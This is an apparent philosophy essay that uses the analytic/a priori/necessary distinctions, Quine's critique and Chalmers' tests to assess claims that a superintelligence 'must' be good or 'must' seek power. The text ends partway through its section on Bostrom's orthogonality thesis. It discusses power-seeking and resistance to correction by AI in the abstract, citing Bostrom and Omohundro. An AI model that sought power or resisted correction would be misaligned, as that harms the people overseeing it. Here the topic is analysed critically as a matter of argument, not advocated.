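# Claims of necessity in arguments about AI values: which are true by definition and which are empirical

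## Analytic, a priori, necessary and likely: four different claims

Arguments about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often end in a claim of necessity. Some authors hold that a sufficiently intelligent machine would have to be benevolent, others that it would have to seek power, maximize some quantity, or resist correction. Often the author states or implies that the conclusion follows from what "intelligence", "goal" or "rational" means, without any need for evidence about actual machines. Philosophers have been sorting claims of this kind for more than two centuries, and their distinctions help to separate the conclusions that are matters of definition from those that depend on how people build AI systems and how the systems behave.

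The claims "a superintelligence must be good" and "a superintelligence must seek power" can represent the other claims of necessity about AI values. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every domain, though authors disagree about whether ethics is one of those domains and how far the AI must exceed humans. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) requires it to outperform large groups of human experts. The first claim is mostly about final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and people defend it by saying that great intelligence brings moral insight. The second is mostly about instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with another goal, and people defend it by saying that power is useful for almost any purpose.

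"Must" has many uses, including making moral demands and reporting evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists ten uses for "cannot" alone, among them the moral demand "you cannot promise to come and then stay at home". Read as a moral demand, "a superintelligence must be good" is not a prediction. Morality demands that nobody commit murder, yet people do. An engineer who means that nobody should build any other sort of superintelligence hasn't yet told us what people will build. For the use that reports evidence, deRosset (2011), in *Kripke on Necessity and A Priority*, gives the example "that must be the pizza delivery person knocking". The speaker has good reason to expect pizza, but doesn't think that it would have been impossible for a neighbour to knock.

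When people say that a conclusion about AI follows from the meaning of a word, they mean something stronger than either of these uses. They also conflate the answers to three separate questions: why a claim is true, how anyone can know it, and whether it could have been false.

### Three questions about a true claim

The term "analytic" describes why a claim is true. An analytic claim is true because of what its words mean, so understanding it is enough to see that it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives the example "Ophthalmologists are doctors." "Ophthalmologists are rich" is not analytic, because its truth depends on what ophthalmologists earn.

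Immanuel Kant, who gave the term "analytic" its present sense, called a judgment analytic when the concept of the subject already contains the predicate. He held that to think of a body is to think of something extended in space, but that one can think of a body without thinking of it as heavy. Containment is a metaphor, and it fits badly with sentences like "if Bob is married to Sue, then Sue is married to Bob". A century later Gottlob Frege replaced it with a procedure. A logical truth is a sentence that stays true whatever one substitutes for its non-logical words. For example, "all doctors that specialize on eyes are doctors" has the same form as "all cats that chase mice are cats". An analytic truth is a sentence that becomes a logical truth when one replaces words with their synonyms. "All ophthalmologists are doctors" is analytic because replacing "ophthalmologists" with "doctors that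 specialize on eyes" gives the first of those logical truths. The procedure assumes that we know which words are synonyms, and W. V. O. Quine argued that every attempt to explain this is circular, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* recounts.

When we apply Frege's procedure to the sentence about power, substituting the definition gives "an AI that far exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every domain seeks power". This has the same form as "a runner who beats nearly everyone at every distance collects stamps", which can be false, so the form doesn't guarantee that the sentence is true. A defender may reply that the analysis stopped too early, and that a full definition of "cognitive performance" would include the pursuit of power. That may be right, but the defender would need to supply the definition.

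A claim is a priori if it can be known without observation, and empirical if its justification requires observation. As Weatherson (2016) points out in *Analytic-Synthetic and A Priori-A Posteriori*, nobody could think about tigers without having had some experiences. On the usual view, however, those experiences only make the thought possible and are not part of the justification for believing that all tigers are tigers.

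People can also easily confuse "can know without observation" with "does know without observation". In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke (1980) considers a computer that reports that some large number is prime. If nobody has done the calculation by hand, people who believe the report are relying on the laws of physics and the construction of the machine, so their evidence is empirical. Someone with enough patience could still have worked it out a priori. A priori reasoning can also be mistaken. deRosset gives 87² = 7596 as an example of something a priori that we might still revise, and the equation is in fact wrong, since 87² is 7569.

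A claim is necessary if it could not have been false, and contingent if it is true but could have been false. On the face of it, this has nothing to do with what anyone knows. In the 1970 lectures that became *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke used the example of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Nobody then knew a priori whether it was true. But whether true or false, it was necessarily so, because arithmetic could not have come out differently.

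### Water and the standard metre

For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers treated "analytic", "a priori" and "necessary" as roughly equivalent. The logical positivists did so on principle, because they thought the only necessary truths, and the only a priori truths, were the truths of logic and whatever can be obtained from them by swapping synonyms. Kripke's cases are the main reason few philosophers now assume the three terms are equivalent.

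"Water is H2O" is an empirical claim, because people first picked out water by its look, its feel and perhaps its taste, and chemists later found out what it consists of. Kripke thinks that a liquid that looked and felt just like water but had a quite different molecular structure would not be water. It would be "fool's water", as iron pyrites is fool's gold. The same holds when we describe how things might have been. If the rivers had contained that liquid instead, they would have contained something other than water. The word "water" refers to the same substance in every situation we describe with it (Kripke calls such a word a "rigid designator"), and that substance could not have been a different substance. Water is therefore necessarily H2O, even though nobody could have learned this by reflecting on the word "water".

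The standard metre is an example of the reverse case, a truth that is contingent and, for the person who defined the unit, a priori. Suppose someone stipulates that "one metre" names the length that a certain stick in Paris has at a certain time. That person then knows, without measuring anything, that the stick is one metre long at that time. Yet the stick might have been longer at that moment, had someone heated it. The definition fixed which length "one metre" refers to, without making the phrase a synonym for "the length of this stick, whatever that might have been".

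This second case is less secure. Speaks (2018), in *The contingent a priori*, notes that the claim may not be a priori for later users of the word, and Salmon (2020), in *Naming and Non-necessity*, reports that such doubts led Kripke to replace the example with a more elaborate one. Kripke already concedes in a footnote that, in some sense, the person who defines the metre learns no new fact about the world. The same point applies to definitions in arguments about AI. If a researcher stipulates that "human-level" names whatever score a certain panel of people got on a certain day, the researcher knows without checking that the panel scored at human level, but learns nothing new about the panel.

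If goodness belonged to the nature of a great intellect as hydrogen belongs to the nature of water, "must" would be true in a very strong sense without the sentence being analytic. Defending either sentence about superintelligence this way would require a finding comparable to what chemists learned by examining water. The analogy is also weak because "water" names a kind of stuff with a hidden structure, so something could resemble water without being water. "Superintelligence" is defined above only by performance, so anything that performs well enough qualifies, and it is hard to see how something could resemble a superintelligence in that respect without being one.

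### Kinds of necessity, and what a forecast needs

The strength of a necessity depends on what rules out the alternative. The table applies four readings of "must" to the sentence about power. High probability is not a kind of necessity, but the table includes it because speakers often use "must" to mean "very probably".

| Reading of "must" | What rules out the alternative | Ordinary case | What "a superintelligence must seek power" would mean |
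|---|---|---|---|
| Logical necessity | Logic, with the help of definitions | All red houses are red | To describe one that does not seek power is to contradict oneself |
| Metaphysical necessity | The natures of things | Gold has atomic number 79 | Anything that did not seek power would be something else, however well it performed |
| Physical necessity | The laws of nature | Nothing travels faster than light | The laws of nature allow no design that avoids it |
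| High probability | Nothing; the alternative is merely unlikely | A pneumonia patient recovers | Most of those that people are at all likely to build would seek power |

Philosophers disagree about the boundary between metaphysical and physical necessity. Some hold that the laws of nature could not have been different, in which case physical necessity is metaphysical necessity. What follows does not depend on who is right.

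A forecast about AI needs only the claim in the bottom row. The claims in the other rows would also support it, but they are much harder to establish and add very little. Another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's ten examples is that one cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour. This is true because nobody has built a fast enough plane, although logic and physics both allow one, and a traveller can rely on it completely. In the same way, "all superintelligences that anyone builds this century will seek power" could be true and well supported even though a harmless one is conceivable. An opponent who describes a conceivable exception therefore refutes the claim of logical necessity but not the forecast. The same applies to a pessimist who answers a forecast of benevolent machines by describing a possible malevolent one.

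The better-known texts are often more careful about these distinctions than the people who repeat them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues only that certain instrumental goals are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He also quotes Stephen Omohundro, who wrote that such tendencies "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The exception means that Omohundro is not claiming the tendencies are necessary. When Bostrom says that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, he means that the combinations are logically possible. He warns in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be difficult in practice.

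Likelihood is relative to evidence. Swartz (1993), in *'The' Modal Fallacy*, gives the example of Josephine, an octogenarian with pneumonia and congestive heart failure. Suppose that 98 per cent of people with pneumonia recover, but only 23 per cent of those who are octogenarians and 11 per cent of those who have congestive heart failure. These premises can all be true together, yet they suggest three incompatible figures for Josephine's chance of recovery, depending on which evidence is used. Similarly, a figure for superintelligences in general, even if somebody had one, would not settle the figure for a system that a particular company has trained in a particular way.

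### The scope error

A mistake in reasoning can make a contingent conclusion look necessary even when every premise is true. Necessarily, if there are exactly eight planets, then the number of planets exceeds seven. There are exactly eight planets. It follows that the number of planets exceeds seven, but not that it necessarily does, because the solar system might have formed with six.

Write □ for "necessarily" and → for "if … then". The three patterns below look alike, and only the middle one is invalid:

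- □(P → Q), and P; therefore Q.
- □(P → Q), and P; therefore □Q.
- □(P → Q), and □P; therefore □Q.

In the premise, the necessity applies to the whole conditional, "if P, then Q". The invalid pattern applies it to Q alone. Swartz blames the way we phrase such sentences in English. We say that if two of Paul's three children are boys, then Paul "has to have" a son. Putting "has to" next to the son makes it sound as though Paul was compelled to have a boy, when he might have had no children.

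Suppose someone defines a superintelligence as a system that surpasses humans in every domain, counts ethics as a domain, and takes surpassing humans in ethics to include acting well. Then, necessarily, if a system is a superintelligence, it acts well. If a company builds a system that is a superintelligence in this sense, we can conclude that the system acts well. We cannot conclude that it could not have done otherwise, or that the company was bound to end up with a system of that kind. But to establish that the system is a superintelligence in this sense, we have to find out by observation whether it acts well, so the definition has moved that question from the conclusion into a premise.

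### Mislabeled necessity and the bridge premise

Many arguments about AI rely on a bridge premise, which says that a definition or theorem applies to actual or expected AI systems. Examples are "this system is a superintelligence in the sense defined" and "the systems that companies will train satisfy the assumptions of the theorem". Even if a theorem is a priori and as necessary as arithmetic, its bridge premise is almost always empirical, because it concerns machines that people have built or may build. A conclusion about those machines needs both the theorem and the bridge premise.

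A conclusion may be called a mislabeled necessity when an argument presents it as true by definition but supports it with a premise that is not. Often this is the bridge premise, which links the agents described in the argument to actual AI systems, and often it is unstated. When an argument proves something about all agents of a certain description, readers who picture the AI systems in the news may think the conclusion is just as certain for those systems.

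A claim can be true even if it is wrongly labelled analytic. Kant gave "gold is a yellow metal" as an example of an analytic judgment. Kripke finds the choice extraordinary, because we could discover that the yellow colour was an optical illusion, or that chemists had misclassified gold and it was not a metal. So Kant was wrong to call the claim analytic, but it is still true, and we check it by examining gold.

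## How to tell an analytic claim from an empirical one

Kant called "gold is a yellow metal" analytic. He can have been wrong only if there is a fact about which claims are analytic, and Quine argued that nobody has ever explained what such a fact would be. If Quine is right, someone accused of passing off an empirical claim about AI as true by definition can simply reply that there is no difference between the two to get wrong.

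### Quine's objections

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) grants that logical truths, such as "no unmarried man is married", are clear enough. He finds "no bachelor is married" less clear, because it becomes a logical truth only after we replace "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man". We therefore need to know what makes two expressions synonyms.

Quine considers several accounts of what makes two expressions synonymous. Dictionaries don't explain it, because lexicographers are empirical scientists who report that people already use the expressions alike. Another account is that two expressions are synonymous if exchanging them in any sentence never makes a true sentence false. This condition is too weak in a language without words like "necessarily". If every creature with a heart has a kidney and vice versa, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" meet the condition,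 although they differ in meaning. Adding "necessarily" to the language would distinguish them, because "necessarily, every creature with a heart has a heart" is true and "necessarily, every creature with a heart has a kidney" is false. But "necessarily" distinguishes them only if it applies to analytic truths and nothing else, so anyone who relies on it must already understand "analytic".

The logician Rudolf Carnap hoped to do better with artificial languages that have explicit "semantical rules", where the analytic statements are those the rules make true. Quine replies that only the heading "Semantical Rules" distinguishes these rules from any other list of truths. He compares the whole series of explanations to "a closed curve in space", because it leads back to the notion it was meant to explain.

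Quine's other argument is that we never test a statement alone. A prediction always depends on many of our beliefs at once, and when it fails we can choose which belief to give up. Quine concludes that "any statement can be held true come what may", if we make large enough changes elsewhere. Someone who believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street, but goes there and sees none, can say they were hallucinating. We can also give up any statement. Some people have proposed giving up even the law of excluded middle, which says that either a statement or its negation is true, in order to simplify quantum mechanics. We therefore can't define analytic truths as the statements that we would keep whatever happened.

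People arguing about AI have many ways to hold on to a claim despite an apparent counterexample. If someone convinced that intelligent machines are kind hears of a cruel one, they can deny that it is intelligent, deny that it is cruel, or reject the reports.

### Replies to Quine

Grice and Strawson (1956), in *In Defense of a Dogma*, answer that Quine asks too much when he wants something close to a strict definition of "analytic" that uses no word from the same family, such as "synonymous" or "necessary". Few words could meet that standard. "Morally wrong", "blameworthy" and "breach of moral rules" also explain one another, and hardly anyone concludes that they are meaningless. Grice and Strawson add that people who use the word "analytic" mostly agree about where it applies, even for sentences that are new to them. They admit that a shared mistake could produce this agreement, but they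 think Quine would need a separate argument to show that it does.

They also give an informal explanation that avoids the whole family of words. Suppose a neighbour says "my three-year-old understands Russell's Theory of Types", a difficult piece of mathematical logic. We wouldn't believe it, but if the child explained the theory and answered our questions about it, we would have to admit that the neighbour had been right. Now suppose the neighbour says "my three-year-old is an adult", and isn't joking or describing how sensible or fully grown the child is. We wouldn't understand this claim. Whatever child the neighbour then produced, we wouldn't conclude that the statement had been literally true, and at most we would see what the neighbour had meant.

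This reaction is a useful sign but can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people at first resisted non-Euclidean geometry and general relativity, and that it is hard to tell a judgment about meaning from a dogmatic belief or a failure of imagination. Someone who says "I can't make sense of an intelligent machine that wants nothing" might be expressing any of these.

Grice and Strawson accept that we could come to reject any sentence we now accept as true, but they distinguish two ways of doing so. We can admit that what we said was false, or we can change what the words mean. If everyone began to call any man who lives alone a bachelor, "no bachelor is married" would become false, though nobody would have discovered anything about bachelors. An analytic sentence is one that we can reject only by changing the meaning of its words. Grice and Strawson allow that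 in some cases, particularly in science, it may be pointless to ask which has happened.

Grice and Strawson find a further weakness in Quine's concession that introducing a new expression purely as an abbreviation creates "a really transparent case of synonymy created by definition". They compare his position to that of someone who understands what it means for one thing to fit another when it was made to fit, but claims not to understand fitting in any other case.

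The philosopher Hilary Putnam agreed that Quine was wrong to deny the distinction, but thought it had little use. His *Is Semantics Possible?* (1970) notes that "bachelor" has an explicit definition ("man who has never been married"), whereas the overwhelming majority of general names have none. Nimtz's *Analytic Truths* (2003) sets out the underlying theory, which Putnam gave in a 1962 essay. "Bachelor" is a one-criterion word. People have a single way of deciding whether someone is a bachelor, so they can't give up "all bachelors are unmarried" and go on using the word as before. "Crow" and "energy" are cluster terms. A bundle of properties governs the use of "crow", and a bundle of scientific laws governs "energy". According to Putnam, we could drop any one item from either bundle and still be talking about the same thing. On his account, analytic truths therefore come from one-criterion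 words and are trivial.

Nimtz objects to Putnam that if the bundle of laws determines what "energy" means, dropping one of them should change the meaning. It would also be a nontrivial analytic truth that something is energy if and only if it satisfies the whole bundle. The objection damages Putnam's account of how cluster terms get their meaning, but not the observation that we recognize crows in several ways, which can give different results. Callaway (1985), in *Meaning without Analyticity*, reports a later view of Putnam's that avoids the problem. On this view, a feature can be part of a word's meaning without belonging to everything the word applies to. Anyone who learns the word "tiger" has to learn that tigers are typically striped, so stripes are part of what the word means, yet "all tigers are striped" is false because there are albino tigers.

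"Intelligent", "rational" and "goal" seem much more like "crow" than "bachelor". We call people intelligent because they learn quickly, solve problems, plan ahead and talk sensibly, and a machine might do some of these things and not others. If so, few interesting claims about intelligence are analytic in the ordinary sense of the word "intelligence", and a speaker who wants one to be analytic has to stipulate a definition first.

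Paul Boghossian distinguishes two senses of "analytic" in a 1997 article that Nimtz quotes. In the metaphysical sense, a statement is analytic if it is true only because of its meaning, and not because of any facts. In the epistemic sense, it is analytic if grasping its meaning is enough to justify believing it. It is hard to see how any statement could be analytic in the metaphysical sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Michael Devitt's discussion of "bachelors are unmarried". Swapping synonyms turns this into "unmarried males are unmarried", but that sentence is still true partly because of a fact about the world, that all unmarried things are unmarried. The epistemic sense avoids this difficulty, and it is the relevant sense when someone claims that we can know something about AI without examining any AI systems.

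Timothy Williamson's *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) argues against the epistemic sense of "analytic". In one example, Peter, a competent speaker of English, thinks that "every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F. He has also come to believe, from a conspiracy theory on the internet, that foxes have never existed. He therefore rejects "every vixen is a vixen". He is mistaken, but other people can talk to him about foxes without trouble, and they wouldn't conclude that he doesn't understand English. Williamson concludes that understanding a sentence, however trivial, never compels anyone to accept it.

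If Williamson is right, it is possible to understand any sentence without accepting it. The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Verbal Disputes* that particular utterances might still be analytic. Suppose someone introduces the word "glub" by stipulating that something is a glub if and only if it is a purple book. A listener who denies this is, at that moment, disagreeing about a word and not about books. Chalmers thinks that even this case isn't entirely clear, because the listener might have unusual views about "if and only if". He adds that people soon start using stipulated words in ways that don't depend on the original stipulation.

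### What the charge of mislabeling needs

To test whether a claim is true by definition, we only need a definition that holds for one conversation. Someone who says that a conclusion about AI is true by definition should be able to give the definition when asked. We can then treat the defined word as an abbreviation, which Quine accepted as a transparent case of synonymy, and replace the word with its definition wherever it occurs. The conclusion then either follows by logic alone or needs a further premise. If that premise is about the world, the speaker was wrong to call the conclusion true by definition.

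The procedure only requires the speaker to fix a meaning for the word and keep to it through one argument. The definition doesn't have to match what most people mean by the word, and the procedure doesn't depend on a boundary between the analytic and the empirical sentences of English. Quine could reply that we might revise the logic as well, which is true, but people who argue about whether an AI would be benevolent or dangerous rarely disagree about logical laws such as excluded middle. If a speaker won't fix a meaning, the conclusion can't be true by definition, because there is no definition for it to follow from.

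Five tests help show whether a speaker has done this. Each is meant to catch a different error, and all of them require judgment.

### Ban the key word

William James described a group of people arguing about whether a man goes round a squirrel. The squirrel is on a tree trunk, and as the man walks round the tree, it moves to keep the trunk between them. James answered that the man does go round the squirrel if "going round" means being north, then east, south, and west of it, but not if the phrase means being in front of the squirrel, then at its right, behind it, and at its left. Once the parties have made this distinction, they have nothing left to argue about.

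Chalmers turns James's remedy into a procedure called the method of elimination. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence they still disagree about, where settling that disagreement would settle at least part of the original one. If they find one, they disagree about more than a word. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal. For example, two people who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can still disagree about whether the defendant held the knife, which they can discuss without the word "murderer". But people who agree about Pluto's size and orbit and dispute only whether it is a planet will find it hard to state their disagreement without the word "planet". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave similar advice in a 2008 essay, *Taboo Your Words*. If two people disagree about whether a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound, banning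 the word "sound" shows that one means vibrations in the air and the other means an experience of hearing.

Chalmers recommends a special case, the subscript gambit, for questions of the form "what is X?" Suppose one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. We call these freedom₁ and freedom₂ and ask what the two people still disagree about. They might disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, which is a substantive question, or they might find that they agree about everything.

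The same device works on "this program is intelligent". Let intelligent₁ mean that the program scores higher than most people on a fixed set of problems, and intelligent₂ mean that it learns to deal with new kinds of problem. Two people who disagree about whether the program is intelligent may agree that it is intelligent₁ but disagree about whether it is intelligent₂. They can then test it on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

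This first test catches two errors. The parties may think they disagree about machines when they only disagree about a word, or one speaker may use a word in one sense in the premises and another in the conclusion. An argument that moves from "the program is intelligent₁" to "the program will cope with unfamiliar problems" sounds reasonable when the speaker leaves out the subscript.

The method has an exception that matters for AI values. Suppose a follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their consequences, disagree about whether an act is right. If we ban "right", they will say "ought", and if we ban that too, they will soon run out of words to express their disagreement. Chalmers doesn't conclude that moral disputes are verbal, because "ought" may express a concept so basic that nothing simpler can replace it. "Conscious" may be another such word. So if two people can't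 restate "a superintelligence must be good" without moral terms, that isn't evidence that their dispute is about words. They can still apply the method to "superintelligence".

People who agree about intelligence₁ and intelligence₂ sometimes still ask which of the two is really intelligence. Chalmers replies that this remaining question is about usage, and that it matters little unless usage itself is important, as it is in law, where somebody's rights may depend on what counts as "marriage" or "murder".

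### Describe a case that fits the definition but not the conclusion

The second test is to try to describe something that satisfies every clause of the definition but lacks the property in the conclusion. If the description contains no contradiction, the conclusion isn't true by definition. This helps us avoid mistaking a familiar association for part of a word's meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who regularly thinks of bachelors as unharried. A harried bachelor still involves no contradiction. The same holds for stronger associations. Even if every creature with a heart has a kidney, we can describe without contradiction one that has a heart and gets rid of its waste through some other organ.

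Whether a claim is analytic depends on the definition the speaker gave, not on the word's usual meaning. If a speaker defines intelligence as skill at achieving goals, a machine that excels at achieving trivial goals satisfies the definition, even if we hesitate to call it intelligent. If the speaker objects that such a machine wouldn't be truly intelligent, the definition was incomplete, and the speaker should add the missing condition.

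A coherent description proves only that the conclusion needs support from somewhere else, and it can't refute a forecast.

When nobody can think of a counterexample, the result is harder to interpret. Putnam suggested that we might discover that the things we call cats are disguised robots controlled from Mars, even though "cats are animals" seems true by definition. Some philosophers dispute what we should say if that happened, but the example does show that people can overlook a possibility until somebody describes it. Someone who claims that a conclusion is true by definition should therefore be able to derive it from the definition, and shouldn't rely on the audience's failure to think of an exception.

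### Check where "must" belongs

The third test catches the scope error, in which the necessity of a conditional leaks into its conclusion. Whoever wins a knockout tournament must have won the final. There are two ways to rewrite this sentence so that the position of "must" is plain:

- It is impossible for someone to win the tournament without winning the final.
- The person who won the tournament could not have lost the final.

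The rules of a knockout tournament guarantee that whoever wins the tournament wins the final, but they don't show that a particular player was bound to win, since that player may have won the final by a single lucky point. One can test a claim about AI by writing it both as a claim that is true by definition and as an empirical claim about particular systems, then checking which version the argument supports and which the speaker goes on to use.

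### Write out the bridge premise

The fourth test is to write down the bridge premise and ask how anyone knows it is true. The error is to treat a conclusion about machines as certain when only the definition is certain.

Chalmers, in *Conceptual Analysis and Ordinary Language Philosophy*, examines arguments that start from the meaning of a word and end with a claim about the world. Suppose someone shows from English usage that people use "free will" to mean being able to act as they wish, and concludes that this is what free will is. An opponent who believes that determinism rules out moral responsibility can accept all of this, deny that free will in this sense has anything to do with moral responsibility, and keep every other opinion. The argument counts against the opponent only if both parties accept what Chalmers calls a role premise, here one that links free will to moral responsibility.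 Studying the word cannot establish that link against someone who denies it.

An argument that applies a definition to a particular AI system needs a premise that the system satisfies the definition. Suppose a speaker defines an intelligent system as one that pursues goals effectively, and concludes that a certain chatbot will pursue goals effectively because it is intelligent. The argument needs the premise that the chatbot is intelligent in the sense defined. If the speaker's evidence is that the chatbot passed a medical examination, the premise is unsupported, because passing shows only that the chatbot can answer questions. If the speaker also concludes that the chatbot is dangerous, the argument needs a further premise about its goals and circumstances, since pursuing a goal effectively is dangerous only for some goals and in some circumstances.

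Once the premises are written out, we can estimate how strongly the argument supports its conclusion. If the definition and the proof are beyond doubt, and we think the bridge premise has a probability of 0.7, the argument supports a probability of at least 0.7 for the conclusion. Other reasons may raise that probability, but the certainty of the proof does not.

### Ask what would count against the claim

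The fifth test is to ask the speaker which observation would count against the claim, and whether they would change the definition to keep the claim true. Quine is right that people can hold on to any statement whatever the evidence, so we learn more if the speaker answers before anyone has made the observation.

The British philosopher Antony Flew illustrated the error with a story. A Scotsman reads in the newspaper about a sex criminal in Brighton, England, and declares that no Scotsman would do such a thing. The next day he reads about a man from Aberdeen, Scotland, who has done something worse. Instead of withdrawing his claim, he says that no *true* Scotsman would do such a thing. By "Scotsman" he had at first meant someone from Scotland, so the report about the Aberdeen man disproved his claim. He then made not committing such crimes part of what he meant by the word, so no report could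 disprove the new claim.

Such moves are persuasive partly because the word keeps its associations when its meaning changes. Charles Stevenson called definitions that exploit this "persuasive definitions" in a 1938 paper of that name. Suppose people use "cultured" to mean widely read and acquainted with the arts, and admire those they call cultured. A speaker who values imagination over learning tells them that the true meaning of "culture" is imaginative sensitivity. If they accept this, they transfer their admiration to a different group of people without having heard any reason to admire them. Stevenson noticed that "real" and "true" are often signs of a persuasive definition. "Intelligent" and "rational" are easy to redefine in this way because people use them to praise as well as to describe.

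Speakers may narrow a definition that they find too broad, provided that they tell the audience and then check whether their earlier statements still hold under the new definition. If the Scotsman did this, he would have to admit that the police cannot use his new claim to decide whether to look for a suspect in Aberdeen.

The test also needs care with claims about what is likely. One superintelligence that didn't seek power wouldn't refute the claim that most would. Someone making such a claim should say which systems it covers and what proportion of exceptions would count against it.

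### Two hundred surgeons

"Real experts do not make elementary mistakes" sounds like a claim that anyone who understands the word "expert" would accept. Suppose that 3 of a region's 200 licensed surgeons make an elementary mistake in one year, such as operating on the wrong knee.

Without the phrase "real expert", a defender of the claim might say "licensed surgeon" or "licensed surgeon who makes no elementary mistakes". The table shows how each replacement affects the claim.

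| | A real expert is a licensed surgeon | A real expert is a licensed surgeon who makes no elementary mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Real experts in the region that year | 200 | 197 |
| Real experts who made an elementary mistake | 3 (1.5%) | 0 |
| "Real experts do not make elementary mistakes" | Empirical and false | Analytic and true |
| Licensed surgeons who made an elementary mistake | 3 of 200 | 3 of 200 |

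Both definitions give the same bottom row, which is the row that matters to a patient who knows only that the surgeon has a licence.

Trying to describe a counterexample gives the same division. If a real expert is anyone with a licence, we can describe one who operates on the wrong knee without contradiction, so the claim isn't true by definition. Under the stricter definition, calling that surgeon a real expert is a contradiction.

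Someone might strengthen the claim to "a real expert cannot make an elementary mistake". Under the stricter definition, no surgeon can both be a real expert and make such a mistake. But any of the 197 surgeons could have operated on the wrong knee that year, and if one of them had, there would have been 196 real experts.

A patient who takes comfort from the claim is relying on a bridge premise, "my surgeon is a real expert". The patient can check this in a register if "real expert" means having a licence. But if it means making no elementary mistakes, the patient has to know already whether the surgeon will make one, which is what the patient wanted to find out.

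Finally, before the year's figures come out, we can ask the defender whether three mistakes would count against the claim. If the defender says yes, and three surgeons (1.5 per cent) then make mistakes, their mistakes refute the claim. If the defender waits for the figures and then says the three were never real experts, the claim is not refuted, but it no longer predicts how many licensed surgeons make mistakes.

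The defender would do better to say that licensed surgeons rarely make elementary mistakes, which the figures support, or to define "real expert" more narrowly without mentioning mistakes. Suppose the defender defines real experts as surgeons who have performed more than a thousand operations, and 120 of the 200 have done so. Somebody then has to check whether any of the three is among the 120. If none is, the claim has passed a test it could have failed, and the patient has some reason to choose an experienced surgeon. The reason isn't very strong, because if each of the 120 had an independent 2 per cent chance of making an elementary mistake in a year, there would still be about a 9 per cent chance that none of them made one (0.98¹²⁰ ≈ 0.09).

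### Where the tests fail

Some claims follow from definitions without seeming to. We can define a circle as the set of points in a plane at the same distance from a given point, or as a closed plane figure of constant curvature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it takes serious geometry to show that these definitions are equivalent. A student who doesn't know the proof might imagine a figure that satisfies only one of them, notice no contradiction, and wrongly conclude that their equivalence is an empirical claim. Asking which observations would count against a claim can mislead too, because none would count against a theorem, even if nobody has been protecting it from refutation. When a speaker offers a proof, we have to check the proof. An argument about AI may contain a surprising theorem that requires no evidence, but evidence becomes relevant when the speaker applies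 the theorem to machines.

Some claims are necessary even though people learn them by observation, as Kripke argued for "water is H2O". The tests correctly show that this claim is not analytic, but they don't show whether a claim that fails them is necessary for some other reason.

The hardest cases are words whose meaning shifts as knowledge grows. Physicists used to define kinetic energy as ½*mv*², where *m* is a body's mass and *v* its speed. Putnam used the example against the idea that definitions are immune to experience, because Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to revise this one. The relativistic formula is

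(γ − 1)*mc*², where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²) and *c* is the speed of light.

The two formulas give almost the same result at everyday speeds and differ by less than 1 per cent even at a tenth of the speed of light, but they differ enormously near the speed of light. Like Flew's Scotsman, physicists changed a definition in response to evidence, but their new formula made precise predictions that experiments could have contradicted, whereas his new definition removed the only prediction he had made. Callaway gives the related example of a community that treats "mass" and "weight" as synonyms. Before Newton, a linguist who shared the community's physics would have had no reason to disagree, though we now know that mass and weight are different quantities.

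"Intelligence" may be a word of this kind. People developed it to describe one another, and in people the abilities to calculate, converse and plan tend to occur together. As engineers build machines that have these abilities in unfamiliar combinations, speakers may change what they mean by the word for good reasons, and there may be no answer to whether an old claim about intelligence has become false or changed its meaning. We can still check an argument twice, once with the older definition throughout and once with the newer one. If the conclusion follows only when the premises use one definition and the conclusion uses the other, the argument fails, whichever definition people settle on.

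## The orthogonality thesis: from possible goals to likely goals

Bostrom defines "intelligence" roughly as instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. In this sense, someone can be highly intelligent and want something absurd. His example, borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Even if this man is irrational, as Parfit thinks, he could still be very good at planning how to get what he wants.

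Using this definition, Bostrom states the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, an agent at more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A superintelligence could want only to count the grains of sand on a particular island, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

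"More or less" allows for exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. "In principle" limits the thesis to what is logically possible.

Armstrong concedes in *General purpose intelligence* that even with these qualifiers the thesis, "taken literally, is false". An agent can't both become more intelligent and keep a goal that only a less intelligent agent could have. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that writing them down would take five planets' worth of material. He also drops the idea that agents can "freely vary", and claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. He doesn't think he can prove even this for the AIs that people could build,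 so for those he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry for the reference site Arbital, Yudkowsky states the claim in the form "there exists at least one possible agent such that...". He adds that it isn't meant to hold for every way of designing an agent. One possible agent for each goal is enough to make the thesis true, even if nobody ever builds any of them.

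### What the supporting arguments establish

David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom uses this to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to have certain beliefs, perhaps about what is good, and that these beliefs would necessarily give it matching motives. If Hume is right, an agent could have the beliefs without the motives.

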